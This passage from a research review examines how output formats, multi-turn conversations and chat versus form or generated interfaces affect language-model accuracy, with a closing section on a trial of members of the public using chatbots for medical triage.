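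If the problem comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer with no mention of a format, then convert the answer in a second turn. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on thinking within a single turn improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

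The second turn sometimes more than recovered the loss. On the science questions, OLMo-3.1-32B's converted answers scored 8 points higher than its original free-form answers. Conversion alone can't make a wrong answer right, so the model may have corrected answers or supplied missing ones in the second turn. Part of the average gain may therefore come from a second attempt.

The same separation is possible within a single reply. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then switching on the constraint. When Nguyen and colleagues used this method on the letter puzzle, Llama-3-8B scored 71%, compared with 2% when it had to reason inside a JSON field. The decoder enforced the format and the four-letter limit in both cases. For the newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 96% and 93%, so the order made only a small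 difference.

### How much room the format leaves for reasoning

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared several kinds of structured output on the same 100 difficult mathematics problems. JSON mode required valid JSON but no particular fields. A heavy schema, described in 1,774 characters of instructions, had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The most restrictive format was a forced function call, in which the model must reply by passing values to another program. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results.

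| Type of output | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51 | 436 |
| Heavy schema | 34 | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10 | 328 |

The 9-point loss in JSON mode could be due to chance with so few problems, but the other losses are too large for that. With the forced call, the model wrote only the values, without reasoning first. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini rarely used it and scored 57%. When the model could reason in one turn and make the call in the next, it scored 59%. The 10% score was therefore an interface effect, since the same model could solve most of these problems and submit the answers in the required form when allowed to reason first.

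The heavy schema's answers were longer than the free-form ones and none reached the length limit, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain its result. The extra fields may have distracted the model, so Fan also tested a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Over three runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 62% with the short free-form prompt, 54% with the detailed prose prompt and 34% with the schema. About 9 points of the loss came from asking for the extra content and about 19 from writing the response as JSON.

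Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an apparently even larger effect, with scores of 89%, 81% and 53%, but most of its loss came from running out of tokens. 49% of its JSON answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its JSON score rose to 84%, slightly above the prose prompt's score at the lower limit.

Much simpler schemas did little harm as long as they included a field for reasoning. With one reasoning field, GPT-4o scored 59% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, against 56% and 59% for free-form answers. When the schema had only an answer field, GPT-4o fell to 17%. GPT-4o-mini still scored 54% and Haiku 90%, possibly because nothing enforced the schema and they could write their working outside it.

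### Whether syntax or lost reasoning does the damage

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues used formats with few fields and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and asking for JSON did not lower Haiku's mathematics score. In Fan's study, its score fell 36 points with a heavy schema and a lower token limit. Fan's problems were harder, but Haiku also did well on them with a simple schema. JSON syntax alone can't explain the drop, because Haiku was also writing JSON when its score didn't fall.

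Lost or disrupted reasoning explains most of the drop in accuracy better than syntax does. Brackets and field names reduced accuracy little when they came after the reasoning, but accuracy collapsed when the format left no place to reason. Syntax still matters when the model has to reason inside it. The open models lost accuracy even with a place to reason, and GPT-4o-mini lost 19 points when using JSON, without running short of tokens.

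Fan proposes that reasoning and formatting compete for a limited capacity, so formatting lowers accuracy when a task is already close to the model's limit. This fits the small losses on easy problems, but Fan infers the role of capacity from accuracy and length and doesn't measure it directly. The evidence that strong models are unaffected is also weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the heavy schema at first but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems with JSON. That difference could be due to chance, and it was smaller with thinking enabled.

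### Whether factual recall suffers too

These studies offer less evidence about factual recall, because none of them focused on short questions that a model must answer from memory. The nearest evidence comes from tasks in which the model chooses or checks an answer. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did about as well as free-form answers on classification, and sometimes better. With JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Similarly, *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) tested 11 models and found that, under constrained decoding, chat models often did worse on tasks that required them to generate text but stayed stable on classification.

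Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with closely matched prompts. On a factual verification task based on German credit data, the model scored 69% in plain text and between 69% and 71% in JSON, XML and YAML. Across the eight tasks, they report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases, but those cases are only 24 pairings of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds.

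Results are mixed on questions that need both knowledge and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about law, physics and philosophy, Fan's heavy schema lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 11, but raised Haiku's by 2. Haiku gained 15 points on law, where the schema may have helped it go through the options one by one, and lost 13 on physics, where it had to derive the answer. Lee and colleagues found few significant effects on the graduate science questions, but with only 198 questions, they could easily have missed small effects.

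Recalling a single fact takes less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so a required format should do little harm to recall if it leaves room for reasoning. An answer-only format is riskier because thinking first helps models recall facts, and a model without a separate thinking phase can't do that if its output must begin with the answer.

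## What happens when information arrives over several turns

Most of the tests so far gave the model its whole task in one message, but people often start a chat with a rough request and add details as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the same tasks, and all 15 models did worse when the details arrived gradually. The models had everything they needed by the last turn, so the loss is an interface effect. Some researchers attribute it to models misreading what the user wants, and others to the models' own earlier replies, which stay in the prompt and can mislead them.

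### One problem presented in five ways

One of the 600 tasks is a school arithmetic problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues used a language model to split each task into pieces, then checked and edited the pieces by hand. The first piece gives the overall aim, in this example to find out how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The other four add that the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In a sharded conversation, the model receives at most one piece per turn and replies each time.

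GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The tested model was not told that more details would follow. A program graded each answer the model gave, and the conversation ended once an answer was right or the user had no pieces left. If the pieces arrive in the order above, a model that answers after the fourth will probably say three hours, and it has to abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

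The table gives results for the two models tested under all five conditions. The scores are percentages averaged over four tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools and solving arithmetic problems.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | The original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Joined pieces | All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
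| Sharded conversation | One new piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Final recap | A sharded conversation, then one message with all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Running recap | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Splitting a task might have dropped a fact or made the task harder to understand. The joined pieces test for this because they contain the same information as the sharded conversation. Across all 15 models, scores with joined pieces were 95.1% of those with the full instruction. The loss is small partly because the researchers had already discarded tasks on which joining the pieces lowered the score by more than a fifth. But models can still solve the remaining tasks from the pieces alone, so lost information can't explain the much larger drop in sharded conversations.

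Scattered information is also only part of the explanation. The last message in the final recap contains the same list as the joined pieces, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The difference is the conversation that came before. The final recap recovered about half of what each model had lost, but software can't easily use it because the last turn isn't known in advance. The running recap, which software could use, recovered about a third of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and a fifth for GPT-4o.

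### The size of the loss

Laban and colleagues summarise their main experiment as a fall from about 90% to 65%, but their detailed results show a larger fall. Averaged over the 15 models and the four tasks above, scores fell from 84% with the full instruction to 49% in sharded conversations, where no model reached an average of 65%. With two further tasks included, captioning tables and summarising documents, models lost an average of 39% of their full-instruction score, ranging from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about half for OLMo 2. Two models trained to think before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest.

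The scoring probably understates the loss. A model gets one attempt when it has the full instruction, but in a sharded conversation it can answer at every turn, and a single right answer counts as success. Suppose a model would get the final answer right half the time and has a 10% chance of answering correctly at each of two earlier turns. Its score would be 1 − 0.9² × 0.5, or about 60%.

Early guesses can succeed because some pieces of information add nothing, like the one about Jay's sister. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a similar set of conversations, in which human checkers also found that some details the designers had marked as necessary only confirmed what a model would assume anyway.

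### Best-case ability and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each condition, which gives a set of ten scores *S*. They define two measures:

- Aptitude, or best-case ability, is the 90th percentile of *S*.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile of *S* minus the 10th.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average between the full instruction and the sharded conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's best and worst sharded conversations on the same task differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than ability.

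This measure of aptitude is easy to score well on when answers are simply right or wrong, because a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has the same 90th percentile as one that succeeds in all ten. The small fall in aptitude shows that models could usually still reach a right answer in some of the conversations, much as a high pass@k would. That is good evidence that the ability still exists, but a user has only one conversation, and it may be one that fails.

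Lowering the temperature doesn't make sharded conversations reliable. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, its unreliability was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at 0. Commercial models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

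When the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and gave one piece per turn, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with only two pieces. But neither model did worse at translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence leaves the existing translation correct, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the answer to the problem about Jay. The drop in reliability therefore seems to come from having to revise earlier work.

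Models also did better when they first answered later in the conversation. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, scores averaged 31% when the first answer came in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the final fifth. This comparison isn't controlled, since models may wait longer on some tasks than on others.

### Whether models misread the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can still do these tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They write the probability of a response *R* to a conversation *C* as a sum over the user's possible intents *I*:

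P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(R | I) is the probability that the model produces response *R* once it has inferred intent *I*, and P(I | C) is the probability that it infers that intent from conversation *C*. If a model infers the right task 60% of the time and solves it in 95% of those cases, it succeeds in 57% of conversations, assuming that solving the wrong task never gives the right answer.

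The formula assumes that once the model has inferred the task, the rest of the conversation has no effect on its answer. This leaves out cases where a model understands the task but repeats a mistake from an earlier reply. The formula expresses the misreading explanation but is not evidence against the rival explanation.

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites the user's requests as one complete instruction for the tested model to answer. Another model wrote general rules for the mediator after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the same four tasks as before.

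| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Sharded with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss for each model. But it also removed the earlier replies from the prompt, and one of its rules was to use only what the user had provided and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could come from a clearer request, the absence of the old replies, or both.

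Liu and colleagues also describe an information bottleneck, in which details that the user leaves out are absent from the conversation. This is true of the early turns, but by the last turn the user has revealed every piece. The mediator had only that conversation and some general rules, so it can't have supplied missing facts. Liu and colleagues later accept that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them. Their test of a memory system supports this later claim, since retrieving earlier facts for GPT-4o-mini raised its average only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

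One of their arguments that bigger models won't help appears to rest on a misreading. They reanalyse data from Laban and colleagues and report that performance drops by a nearly constant 60% or so across models. But in the original results, models *kept* an average of 61% of their full-instruction score, so the average loss is 39%. The loss is not especially constant either, since GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score in the table above and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 36%.

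### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder and left the user's messages in place. This partly restored accuracy on sharded arithmetic problems. In some cases, the model with the full history had carried an invented detail or faulty reasoning from turn to turn.

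A model's earlier replies can introduce errors into its later ones, a problem called context pollution. In logs of real chats, a language model acting as judge flagged it in about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. In one chat, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting data, and then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The new code wrongly kept a setting from the UMAP code.

Long prompts can also make models' answers worse regardless of what the prompts contain. To separate the effect of length from that of the earlier replies' content, Huang and colleagues took 96 of the polluted replies, swapped the earlier replies for unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply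 it no longer sees. The absence of pollution also doesn't show that the new answers were good.

A larger experiment found a much smaller average benefit. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished sharded conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%. These models had scored about 19 points lower on average in sharded conversations than with the full instruction, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

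The average combines large gains and large losses. Accuracy rose by 22 points on calling software tools and fell by 13 on programming. DeepSeek V3.2 got worse by 15 points overall, while the other four models improved. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change fixed 51% of the conversations that had failed, but made 15% of those that had succeeded fail. Since successes had been more than twice as common as failures, the new failures cancelled much of the gain.

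Some of these changes might have happened if the model had answered again with its history intact. Li and colleagues tested this on 40 conversations with the open model Qwen3-14B. The model scored 36 points higher with its replies removed than when it answered again with them in place, so chance doesn't explain the benefit in those conversations. But the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, which are the most likely to contain harmful replies. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length worked as well as replacing them with the single word, which fits the earlier finding that length is not the cause.

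The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. About 64% of the conversations had at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Of the individual removals, 32% helped, 11% hurt and the rest changed nothing. Harmful replies were not consistently the most recent, so a simple rule such as dropping the latest reply wouldn't reliably find them.

### Restating the task without the replies

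A system can also discard the model's replies and rebuild the task from what the user said. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on all 107 sharded database tasks. The table compares accuracy for different versions of the same conversations.

| What the model receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1 |
| The user's messages without the model's replies | 69.2 |
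| The user's pieces joined in one message | 63.6 |
| A task description rebuilt from the user's messages | 75.7 |
| A faithful summary of the whole conversation | 53.3 |

For the rebuilt version, a second model wrote the task description from the user's messages alone, then checked the earlier replies against it and passed on only the work it judged correct. The summary also shortened the conversation, but its score was even lower, at 47.7%, in a version that used more computation than the rebuild. Shortening the history or using more computation therefore isn't enough, because a faithful summary preserves the model's mistakes.

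The rebuilt description also beat the joined pieces, which contain no replies, so part of its advantage must come from stating the task more clearly, as Liu and colleagues would expect. The two explanations are compatible because a bad reply can make a model misread the next request.

Mistakes in the first model's replies can carry over to a second model that reconstructs the task from the conversation. In a small test on difficult arithmetic tasks, accuracy was 60% without the second model's analysis. Adding that analysis to the conversation raised accuracy to 80% when the second model had extracted the task from the user's messages alone, but lowered it to 40% when it had also seen the replies.

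Laban and colleagues suggest that a user whose chat has gone wrong should ask the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then take the result to a new chat. The model's earlier mistakes would still be in its context while it consolidates, so users may do better to restate their requirements themselves.

### When later turns depend on earlier replies

Removing the model's replies works in sharded conversations because the user's messages contain the whole task. Many other requests depend on an earlier reply, such as when a user asks the model to sharpen the second sentence of a draft it wrote. *Agentic Context Management* calls such turns referential and reports results for tasks that depend entirely on them.

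In the tau2-bench test, a model acts as a customer-service agent for a telephone company and uses software tools to diagnose faults. With the whole conversation, GPT-5.4 scored 68%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70% and Kimi-K2.6 79%. Without their earlier replies, all three scored 0%. The results of their diagnostic checks existed only in those replies, so the models repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. Rebuilding the task avoided this failure but never scored higher than keeping the whole conversation.

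A milder form of the same problem may explain why removing replies hurt performance on programming tasks in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The simulated user had written its messages in response to the original replies, and a message such as "yes" means little without the question it answered. Removing replies can also remove early drafts of a program, which can be useful starting points even when they need changes.

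### Newer models and requests that change

Newer models still lose accuracy when they receive a task one piece at a time. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16 across six tasks. They measured a loss of 19 points for the older GPT-4o, compared with 28 in the results of Laban and colleagues on the same tasks. The newer experiment, by Li and colleagues, used a temperature of 0 and graded only the final reply, so the size of the loss depends on how the test is run as well as on the model.

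*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) separates the effect of revealing details gradually from the effects of other changes users make. The simulated users could reveal a detail late, revise one they had already given, or switch to a related task that kept some of the earlier context. Every conversation ended with the original benchmark task, so the usual grader could check the final answer. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent when each kind of change happened twice.

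| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Late details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revised details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Late details alone lowered GPT-5.5's arithmetic score by only 3 points, whereas Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's fell by 25 points in fully sharded conversations. The difference may be partly due to a better model and partly to an easier test, which added details in only two later turns and always included at least one in the first message. With 50 to 200 tasks per column, many of the small differences could be due to chance. The 19-point drop on search is too large to dismiss, although oddly the model did better when the test combined late details with revisions and task switches.

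Some of the worst scores reflect resource limits. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored 0% on software repair when the three kinds of change were combined. GPT-5.1 had been using up its 100 allowed tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files, so its score is weak evidence of whether it understood the request.

This experiment also tested the misreading explanation directly. After each turn on the arithmetic tasks, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two late details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two task switches. Misreading therefore looks like a real problem when users switch tasks, but it can't explain much when they just add details, at least for this model and in conversations this short.

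Restating the user's complete current request at every turn helped here too. In conversations with task switches, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. The remaining gap is only five questions out of 100, so it may be due to chance.

### Whether turns hide stored facts

Nearly all of these tasks test what a model can do with information in the prompt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) comes closest to testing recall of facts from training. It splits 750 questions, each combining several facts, across turns. For example, a user might first ask about a programme and then add that its creator voices a certain character. Ten models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.6 Luna, answered without access to documents.

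The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. It averaged 23.0 for the full question and 19.0 in sharded conversations. It fell 2.5 points with the pieces joined in one message and another 1.5 with them spread over turns, so more of the loss came from rewording the question than from the turns. The turns may account for somewhat more than 1.5 points, because the researchers counted the best answer in each conversation, which again favours sharded conversations, where the model has more attempts.

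Models also failed to use facts they had been given. In other tests, a search system supplied documents at each turn. Handa and Azad compared cases in which the single question and the sharded conversation had both retrieved every passage needed for the answer. The sharded conversations still scored 11.6 points lower. Across all tests with documents, unreliability rose by 47%, while best-case scores fell by only 1.9 points.

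Spreading information over several turns therefore seems to impair how models use that information much more than it limits their access to what they know. Models can still do the task, since most of the lost performance returns when the user puts the same pieces in a single message. Adding a recap while the old conversation remains in context recovers less. The evidence on stored facts is thinner, and it comes from questions that also require the model to combine several facts. A question that asks for a single fact in one message gives the model all the information at once, so this effect gives little reason to think that such a question would fail to elicit what the model knows.

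## Human users, and interfaces other than a chat window

The simulated users in sharded conversations had every detail of the task and revealed them all by the last turn. A person with a real problem may not know which details matter, and must also interpret the reply. A model can therefore be of little help even if it would answer a complete question correctly.

### A randomised trial with members of the public

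Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had compiled the relevant conditions. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

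Participants in three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those in a control group could use whatever they normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked the same questions directly. The table gives results in percent.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
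|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition came up in the user's chat | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group did so in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and its lead over each group using a model was statistically significant. People using a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

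The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so a model that listed five conditions had an advantage over a person who named one, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The same rule applied to the control group and to people with a model, so it can't explain why the control group did better.

### Where the right answer was lost

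The loss occurred in two steps. Relevant conditions came up in about 69% of chats, 26 points below the models' average when they worked alone. The share of users' final answers that named a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower.

The first drop occurs partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor given the same message would also have struggled, so a wrong answer here doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it.

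The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused too narrowly on an incidental term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but their transcripts show that only the user told to seek emergency care said the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The missing detail may explain part of the difference in advice.

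The second drop happened after the model had given a relevant condition. In at least roughly half of the chats that contained one, the user's final answer did not include a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some users relied on the model's tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the reply could cover.

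This second loss does not involve latent knowledge, because the information appeared in an ordinary reply. The first loss involves it only partly, because some users had not supplied the symptoms. The 60-point gap between models alone and people using them therefore measures what is lost in the whole exchange between a person and a model, and is a poor measure of how much of the model's knowledge a chat conceals.

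### Why the trial can't single out the chat window

Everyone who had a model in this trial used it through chat. No group used the same model through a form that asked about the pain or a page that ranked the possible conditions. The control group had a different interface, but also different sources of information. When the models were tested alone, they received a complete description and no person chose the final answer, so two things changed at once.

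At the end of each conversation, researchers could ask the model to answer the two questions using only what the user had told it. The difference between that score and its score with the full scenario would measure the loss from incomplete descriptions and the conversation. The rest of the loss would come from the user's choice. This would not show whether another interface does better, which would require testing a group that uses one.

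### Newer models and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with newer models and human participants. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, most other evidence about chatbots for checking symptoms is about what people report or intend rather than what they do.

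Simulated patients predicted the trial's human results badly, although they would be a cheap way to update it. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. They also varied too little, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

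How hard a scenario was for simulated patients did not reliably predict how hard it was for people. A regression slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation matched a 10-point difference among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for levels of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. This is also a reason to be cautious about multi-turn tests in which a language model plays the user.

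*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with four scripted patients. One patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which together suggest a dangerous complication. In nine of the 12 combinations of patient and model, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. This number fell to zero when an added system prompt told the models to ask first about whatever could change the urgency. With the same prompt, the number of conversations with a summary that the patient could read to a clinician rose from zero to ten.

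The weights stayed the same, so the change in the models' behaviour came from the interface, and any developer could produce it. But the instruction had asked for most of the behaviour that the researchers counted, so the result mainly shows that the models complied. In the vomiting case, none of the three models initially asked about chronic illness or regular medication, which would have revealed the diabetes, and only one asked when given the instruction. The researchers ran each combination once, and scripted patients can't show whether real patients would answer the questions or follow the advice.

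### Forms that ask for the facts

A form can ask for details that a user wouldn't think to mention. Doctors do the same when they take a patient's history, and the answers help greatly with diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Hampton and others in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

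*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared a form with a chat on a public symptom-checking website. Both versions used the same medical engine, a probabilistic program with information on more than 900 diseases. In the chat version, a language model turned the user's free text into symptoms for the engine and presented the engine's questions and conclusions as dialogue. The researchers analysed 116,890 completed sessions from 2025.

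| | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 100,533 | 16,357 |
| Share of started sessions that users completed | 73% | 54% |
| Median length | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Median number of symptoms and risk factors recorded | 32 | 36 |

The chat recorded slightly more information but took nearly twice as long, and fewer people finished it. The medians cover only people who finished, who were probably more patient. The chat included an extra open question about recent changes in the user's life, which probably explains why 13.3% of chat users reported a stressful situation, compared with 1% of form users. People chose which version to use, so differences between the groups may reflect who chose each version. Two of the researchers' listed affiliations are with Infermedica, which makes the website.

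Marecka and colleagues did not check the advice in these sessions against a doctor's diagnosis, so their figures can't show which version was more accurate. The figures also don't measure access to a language model's medical knowledge, because the engine supplied the medical knowledge in both versions. The same design would measure that access if a language model replaced the engine and patients were randomly assigned to a form or a chat.

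### The argument that chat overloads the reader

A form helps with what the user puts in. Other designs aim to make the output easier to use, as in Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, who argues from cognitive psychology that chat is a poor interface for analysing data. Earlier results scroll out of sight, and people can hold only about four items in mind at once. Reddy writes the overload as

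O = max(0, m − v − W)

where *m* is the number of items a person needs for the task, *v* is the number visible on the screen and *W* is the capacity of working memory. If a task involves eight items and the chat shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. A side panel that keeps four items in view reduces it to zero.

These numbers are illustrations, and Reddy has no new data. His comparison of how long actions take in a chat and in a graphical interface is also an estimate. The paper's evidence comes from other work, including a 2022 experiment by Nguyen and others in which people reported more mental effort with chatbots than with menus for the same tasks. As a counterexample, Reddy discusses StatZ, a guided chat program that reportedly did better than established graphical statistics software, especially for beginners. His explanation is that the program's suggestions supply expert knowledge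 that users would otherwise need. This is plausible, but it means that mental effort depends on more than whether the interface is a chat.

The formula also fits the medical trial poorly. Two or three suggested conditions fit in working memory, yet people chose among them little better than at random. The symptoms and levels of care could also be counted as items, but the formula doesn't specify what *m* includes. Users in that trial probably lacked the medical knowledge to judge the suggestions, and keeping more of them on the screen would not have given them that knowledge.

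*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) notes that most direct comparisons of chat and graphical interfaces predate the current generation of agents built on language models. One comparison it describes connected two interfaces to the same decision-support program, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the interface, but the conversational version did not use a language model.

Two recent projects compared chatbots based on language models with dashboards for industrial work. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) connected GPT-4o to the same machine signals, alarms and maintenance records that the dashboard displayed. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) found neither interface better overall. When asked which one gave them more confidence, eight participants chose the chatbot, eight the dashboard and four both. Giving both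 interfaces the same data makes these comparisons fairer, but they test access to company records that the model had not learned in training.

### Interfaces that a model builds for the task

A language model can also reply to a request by writing a small program with buttons, charts or forms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, asked people to compare such interfaces with text replies to 100 requests. When Claude 3.7 produced both, people preferred the generated interface in 84% of cases and the text in 12%. In a second test, 76 people supplied 380 requests of their own, and the gap narrowed to 50.8% for the interface and 41.1% for the text.

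The interfaces and the chat replies differed in more than format. The system that built the interfaces could search the web and revise its work up to five times, so it had more information and computation. The researchers also removed interactive content from the 26% of Claude's chat replies that contained it, which may have left some of those replies incomplete.

Most importantly, this experiment measured what people liked, and a polished page can contain the same error as a paragraph. Many participants thought both versions answered the request reasonably well, yet among comments about credibility, 86.5% favoured the generated interface. *Auto-Slides* (2025) reports a similar preference for slides made from research papers over a GPT-4 chat about the same papers, but again different systems produced the slides and the chat.

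*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) measures success on 300 tasks in which a simulated user wants something, such as a change to a flight booking, but leaves out some of the details. The model looks up records, builds a form with the available options, and uses the submitted choices to update a database. A task counts as solved only if the database ends up exactly right. The researchers ran nine models in this system and in three text-based agent programs, with the same tasks and tools.

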